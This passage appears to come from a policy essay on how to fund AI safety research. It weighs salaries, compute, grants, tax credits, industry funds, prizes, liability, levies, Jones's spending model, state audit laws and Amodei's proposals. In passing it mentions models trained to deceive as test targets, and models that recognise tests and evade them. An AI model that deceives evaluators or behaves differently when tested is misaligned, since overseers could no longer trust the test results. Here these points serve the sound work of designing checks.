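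Public bodies also struggle to match company pay. The AI Security Institute has advertised research jobs at up to £145,000 a year, while Anthropic has offered salaries above $300,000, plus shares, for research roles in San Francisco. Some people accept less money to work in government, as Irving did after working at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A team that relies on such people may still lose them when they have children or a mortgage. Donors have more freedom to raise pay. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving says it has encouraged grant recipients to budget for higher salaries and more computing power.

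Computing power is even harder for a small public programme to provide. The Alignment Project has £5 million (about $6.7 million) in Amazon credits. Anthropic spent that much on short-term computing every three hours when it was short of capacity in the third quarter of 2026. Theoretical work may need little computing power, but testing whether a safety method works on the largest models takes much more than the credits can buy.

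Politicians can also cut research budgets or change their priorities. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Summary of federal obligations and outlays* gives preliminary figures for US agencies' research and development commitments in the 2025 fiscal year. Commitments for basic research fell by 4.5%, from $47.5 billion to $45.4 billion, before adjusting for inflation. Commitments for experimental development, the kind of work that companies already fund most heavily, rose by 4.4%.

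Commitments for basic research in computer and information sciences fell far more steeply, by 44%, from $3.9 billion to $2.2 billion. They had risen by 66% the year before, so the 2025 figure was only about 7% below that of 2023. Such swings are a problem in themselves, because a laboratory that hires doctoral students in a good year still has to support them in a bad one. Andrews and Shaffer, who work for the Association of American Universities, warned in *Growing Imbalance in U.S. R&D Spending Threatens Long-Term Innovation Leadership* that basic research remains vulnerable to the current administration's efforts to cut or delay federal science funding.

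Companies may not make up for cuts in public research funding. In a 1984 study that David and colleagues reviewed, Edwin Mansfield and Lorne Switzer asked executives at 25 firms how they would respond to changes in federal funding for energy research. The executives said that for each extra federal dollar, their firms would spend six cents more of their own money over two years. For each dollar lost, they would spend 25 cents less over two years and another 19 cents less in the third. The study is small and old, but if AI companies responded in the same way, a cut in public funding would reduce private research too.

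A change of government can alter a safety programme without ending it. The United States created an AI Safety Institute in 2023, and in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name that February. Research may continue under the new names, but they may discourage scientists whose work does not fit the new priority.

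Public researchers often need help from the companies they study. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reported that a lack of direct access to leading models' weights (the numbers that determine how they behave) and training data had hampered the British institute's tests. The access that companies did give was voluntary. A government can pay for an experiment on a commercial model, but it needs a law or a contract to make the company allow it.

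The Biosecurity Lab will depend on companies even more. OpenAI and Anthropic could each provide up to a third of its £300 million total support. If its scientists found that one of those companies' models made it easier to create a dangerous germ, they would have to report a fault in a major backer's product.

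## Ways to pay for the missing research

Companies leave safety research undone for several reasons, and no single remedy deals with all of them. A grant can pay for a study that would mainly benefit rivals, but it gives an AI company no new reason to protect third parties. The threat of a lawsuit may give it that reason, but does not make it more willing to wait twenty years for results.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Who pays | Who chooses the topics |
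|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted grants | Spillovers and delay | Taxpayers | Officials and expert reviewers |
| General tax credits | Spillovers | Taxpayers | Companies |
| Joint industry funds | Free riding among rivals | Member companies | The fund's managers |
| Prizes and purchase commitments | Delay | A government or donor, after success | The funder sets the goal and researchers choose the method |
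| Liability and compulsory insurance | Harm to outsiders | Companies and their insurers | Companies and their insurers |
| Levies | Harm to outsiders and free riding | AI companies or buyers of chips | Whoever spends the money |
| Compulsory audits and tests | Harm to outsiders | Developers | Lawmakers and auditors |

### Grants and tax credits

A general tax credit refunds part of whatever a company spends on research. It is simple to run because officials don't choose projects, but it mostly supports the kinds of research companies already prefer. If American companies had received such a credit in 2023, only about six cents of each dollar would have gone to basic research.

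Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde (2019), in *Back to Basics*, argue that a uniform credit can make the mix of research worse. They modelled an economy in which a basic discovery can help several industries, while applied research improves products in only one. They fitted the model to data on French companies from 2000 to 2006. Companies active in more industries spent a larger share of their research money on basic work, as Nelson's argument implies. Akcigit and colleagues used this pattern to estimate that companies don't take into account 68% of the benefits their basic research brings to other industries.

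In their model, companies competing for the same customers do too much applied research. An ideal planner would move money from applied to basic research without spending much more in total. A uniform subsidy adds to the excess of applied research. The best policy they found pays 49% of the cost of basic research and 11% of the cost of applied research.

Separate subsidy rates for basic and applied research give companies a reason to relabel applied work as basic. Akcigit and colleagues found that separate rates keep most of their benefit if companies misclassify less than about half of the research. Their model measures economic growth and leaves out accidents, so 49% is not a recommended rate for AI safety. A credit for all AI research would have a similar fault, because most of the money would pay for more capable models.

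A tax credit could cover only safety research. *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, 2025) mentions such a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. But a company could then claim the credit for training with human feedback, which it would do anyway to improve its product. Grants are less likely to fund work companies would do anyway, because the funder picks the topic and can insist on publication, but officials need enough expertise to pick well.

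Fox mainly proposes a Global Alignment Fund backed by governments. Fox put world spending on alignment at no more than $400 million a year, and calculated that 11 countries could raise it almost tenfold by adding 1% of their public research budgets. The $400 million estimate dates from March 2025 and is probably now too low. If Anthropic spends 6% of its research budget on safety, that alone is more than $1 billion a year, although its figure covers more than alignment.

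### Joint industry funds

Companies can also pool their money, so that none pays alone for results that all of them use. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. In October 2023, they and several donors started a research fund of just over $10 million, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. Anthropic alone spends an estimated equivalent of that sum on safety about every three days.

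The fund's second round gave more than $5 million to 11 of more than 100 proposed projects, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* in December 2025. Applicants waited about a year for a decision. Most of the projects test models or build defences against biological and computer attacks, which is closer to applied than basic research. Two deal with groups of interacting AI agents, a subject that company researchers had largely neglected.

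The Meridian Institute, the outside organisation that ran the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum, which is the companies' own association, took over and now manages grants for independent tests of the companies' models. It plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent problems, which leaves little room for open-ended research.

The fund's small size fits the theory of free riding. One solution is a pledge that binds a company only once its rivals have pledged too. A government can also make contributions compulsory. American cattle sellers, for example, must pay $1 a head into a fund for promotion and research.

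Even a well-financed joint fund would probably ignore benefits to outsiders. If the detection method in the earlier example cost $300 million, a joint fund of the five AI companies would still turn it down.

### Prizes and purchase commitments

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues suggest that governments supplement grants with prizes and advance market commitments. An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product at a set price if somebody develops it. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in this way for vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poor countries. Drug companies already had suitable vaccines close to approval, so the promise mainly encouraged them to build factories and supply the vaccines cheaply. The example is therefore weaker evidence that such a promise can pay for a discovery.

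A distant reward also has to be very large to influence an impatient company. The earlier project costs $100 million and eventually brings the company $240 million, which it discounts at 15% a year. The table shows the smallest extra payment that would persuade the company to go ahead if success were certain.

| When the funder pays | Benefit arrives in 10 years | Benefit arrives in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
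| At the start | $41 million | $85 million |
| After a milestone in year 3 | $62 million | $130 million |
| When the project succeeds | $165 million | $1.4 billion |

The twenty-year prize would have to be more than twice the project's total benefit of $600 million, so a patient government would do better to pay early. With a prize, the public pays nothing for failures. A milestone payment keeps part of that advantage and costs much less.

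Milestones work only if early results can show whether the research is on course. To guard against misleading test scores, a funder that rewards progress on detecting deception could secretly train a set of models to deceive, withhold them from researchers, and pay only for methods that catch them.

Prizes suit basic research poorly when nobody can describe the result in advance. Pasteur would not have won a prize for noticing that some of his chickens survived chicken cholera, because nobody had asked for that result. Rewarding promising ideas is more flexible. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, paid $274,000 for partial answers to how to train a model so that its answers reflect the information encoded in it. But judges then have to decide which ideas are promising, like grant reviewers.

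### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability makes a company count harm to outsiders as its own cost. Bengio and colleagues want the law to hold developers responsible for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, including harm from releasing a powerful system whose behaviour they knew they could not predict.

Liability can make research profitable for companies, but it doesn't settle which of them will do it. Suppose courts held the five AI companies liable for a quarter of the $2 billion in harm that the detection method would prevent, split equally among them. Each would then gain $150 million from the method instead of $50 million. If the method cost $120 million, any one of them would profit from paying for it alone, though it would still prefer that a rival pay. If the method cost $300 million, at least three would have to split the cost to profit.

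Liability can also discourage companies from studying their own models' dangers. A law could reduce their fear of lawsuits by limiting how claimants use safety findings that a company has published and acted on. It would still do little about harm that several companies' agents caused together.

Compulsory insurance would help with harms too large for a developer to pay for. Before releasing a model or a robot, the developer would have to buy cover for injuries to other people, as car owners do in most countries. Competing insurers might still underfund research that also saved their rivals money.

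Germany avoids this problem because the statutory accident insurers that funded the Mainz study of robot contact do not compete for members. A similar arrangement could pay for research on how falling humanoids injure people, because doctors can measure the injuries and insurers can estimate their cost. Insurers would find it much harder to price a catastrophe that has never happened, and if the law limited their cover, the public would bear the largest losses.

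### Levies and the one-third proposal

In a paper published in final form in *Science* in May 2024, Bengio and colleagues call on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

A company that now spends $6 of every $100 in its research budget on safety could raise safety's share to a third by spending $47 on it and keeping its other research the same, which would increase the whole budget by 41%. It could also keep the budget at $100 and move about $27 from capability research to safety. Either choice would put it at a disadvantage against rivals that ignored the proposal, so the companies most worried about falling behind would be the least likely to volunteer.

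A compulsory minimum would remove that disadvantage but give companies a large incentive to relabel work. The proposal's topics range from interpreting models to testing them for dangerous abilities, so a company could meet the target without doing more basic research. Its managers would also still choose the questions and decide what to publish.

A levy on companies' research and development spending could fund an independent board, which could support topics companies avoid and require open publication. At its rate of spending in early 2026, Anthropic would pay about $195 million a year under a 1% levy, more than Coefficient Giving's record grant to Resolution. But the board could become too close to the industry, or a government short of money could divert the levy to other uses.

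The Stanford economist Charles Jones has raised the idea of taxing GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, to pay for safety research, according to Gilson (2026). A chip tax would be easier to collect than a tax on a vaguely defined research budget. But it would fall on university researchers and on people using AI harmlessly, and developers might move their computing abroad.

### Jones's model of how much to spend

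Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how much of its income a society should give up to make extinction less likely. In the model, people face a single danger at the end of a ten-year period. Spending a share *x* of national income in each of those years reduces the probability of extinction to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the probability if nobody spends anything, φ is the part of the danger that money can remove, and α sets how quickly spending removes it. Jones's main case has a 1% danger, half of it removable, and assumes spending one year's gross domestic product (GDP) would eliminate half of the removable part. It values a life at $10 million, as American regulators commonly do, and gives no weight to future generations.

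With these inputs, Jones calculates that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the danger from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. On average the best amount was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the danger was very small or money did little to reduce it.

Jones's main result looks too high given its own assumptions. Spending a year's GDP, or about $85,000 per person, would remove half of the 0.5% risk that can be removed, or 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, so the spending would cost more than three times its benefit. The formula appears to measure the value of life in years of income but count ten years of spending as one.

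With costs and benefits on the same scale, the first dollar of spending would pay for itself only if the danger were above roughly 2.5%. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was higher, at 5% or more. Heavy spending may therefore still be justified, but only if the danger is greater than the 1% in the main case or the spending works better.

The most important unknown is how much safety spending reduces the danger. Jones's rougher calculation assumes that every 1% increase in spending cuts the danger by 0.01% of its size, which makes the first dollars far more effective. Multiplying that effectiveness (0.01) by the danger (1%) and the value of a life (180 years of consumption) gives 1.8% of GDP. Spread over ten years, this is 0.18% of GDP a year, or about $56 billion annually for the United States. Nobody has measured the effect of safety spending well enough to choose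 between the two assumptions.

Gilson reports that Jones now recommends spending at least 1% of GDP, more than $310 billion a year. That is over twice what the whole United States spends on basic research in all fields. The model covers anything that reduces the danger, including defences and precautions, so it doesn't show how much of the money should go to research. Such a large, sudden increase would also push up researchers' pay, as federal money did in Goolsbee's study.

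### Audits and incident reports

Governments can create demand for safety work by requiring companies to buy it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. The developer pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

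This is the first American law to require such audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law firm expects a shortage of qualified auditors, because financial auditors know little about AI safety and many safety researchers have never done a formal audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start leaves time to train more. But an auditor will have few possible clients, and may hesitate to offend one that could hire somebody else the next year.

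The audit requirement funds checking more than research. Each developer writes its own safety plan, and the auditor checks whether the developer followed it and met the law's requirements. If the plan calls for a deception test, the auditor can confirm that the company ran the test without knowing whether it works on a model that recognises the test. The state also charges developers fees, but only to cover the cost of administering the law.

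The Act's penalties are unlikely to change research budgets much. A first violation costs at most $1 million, which Anthropic spends on research and development in about 27 minutes. Only the state's attorney general can sue under the Act, so it gives injured people no new claim. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a danger of seriously harming more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage in one incident, so a robot that killed one child would fall outside that definition.

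California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Illinois's law and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, allow 72 hours. All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These reports could show researchers which failures happen outside the laboratory, as the federal investigation of Uber's fatal crash did for driverless cars. But Illinois exempts its reports from freedom-of-information requests, and from 2029 its agency will publish only anonymous, combined information.

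Companies that sell audits may develop better tests to win business, and will train people who can later do research. They have less reason to fund a long study of whether any current test is sound, especially if every competitor could use the answer. Drug regulation created a large market for clinical trials, but the Framingham study still needed public money.

### Amodei's proposals

Anthropic's chief executive wants federal law to go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside companies, limits on AI systems improving their successors, and a slower pace for the industry. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that government agencies or licensed organisations would test every frontier model. The government could then block a model's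 release, training or internal use if it posed an unacceptable danger to the public.

A power to block releases would give companies a much stronger reason to pay for research than a $1 million fine. If a new model would raise Anthropic's quarterly sales of $17 billion by 10%, each week of delay would cost about $130 million in revenue. The company would then have a strong reason to pay for a faster way to prove that the model was safe, but also for anything else that satisfied the testers, so the value of the research would depend on how good the tests were.

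None of the five elements sets aside money for basic research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says governments and industry should ensure that independent evaluators "have funding", so the company does not assume that fees for tests will be enough. Slowing the industry could also help, because a three-year study is more useful if the models it examines are not obsolete by the time it ends. The 14-day wait that Anthropic now imposes before a new model can help improve later ones is much too short to have this effect.

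The proposals are far from becoming law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Democrats will control Congress from January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto any such bill.

### Objections from supporters of private funding

People who think private money is enough can point out that many software firms already pay for a security review known as SOC 2, which no law requires, because business customers ask for it. Buyers could also ask for proof that an AI model is safe. The comparison works for risks to the buyer, such as a leak of its own data, but not for harm to strangers.

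Competition for staff may push companies further on safety than customers do. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and says those companies then became more interested in those practices. Despite this market pressure, Amodei still wants compulsory rules. In a passage that Stanton quotes, he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single careless company could endanger everyone.

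Supporters of private funding also have reason to suspect the motives behind new rules. Anthropic can afford tests that might ruin a smaller competitor. Auditors will lobby for more audits, much as Kealey and Ricketts expected subsidised scientists to lobby for more subsidies. Illinois exempts smaller companies from its audits, which addresses part of this objection.

Compulsory payments could also replace research that companies already do. If a company that spends 6% of its research budget on safety had to pay a levy of 1% of that budget, it could offset the cost by cutting spending on its own safety teams by the same amount. The public would gain control over a sixth of the money, and perhaps more published results, but total spending on safety would stay the same. A law could make such cuts visible by requiring companies to report their safety spending every year in a common format, though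 somebody would still have to decide what counts as safety.
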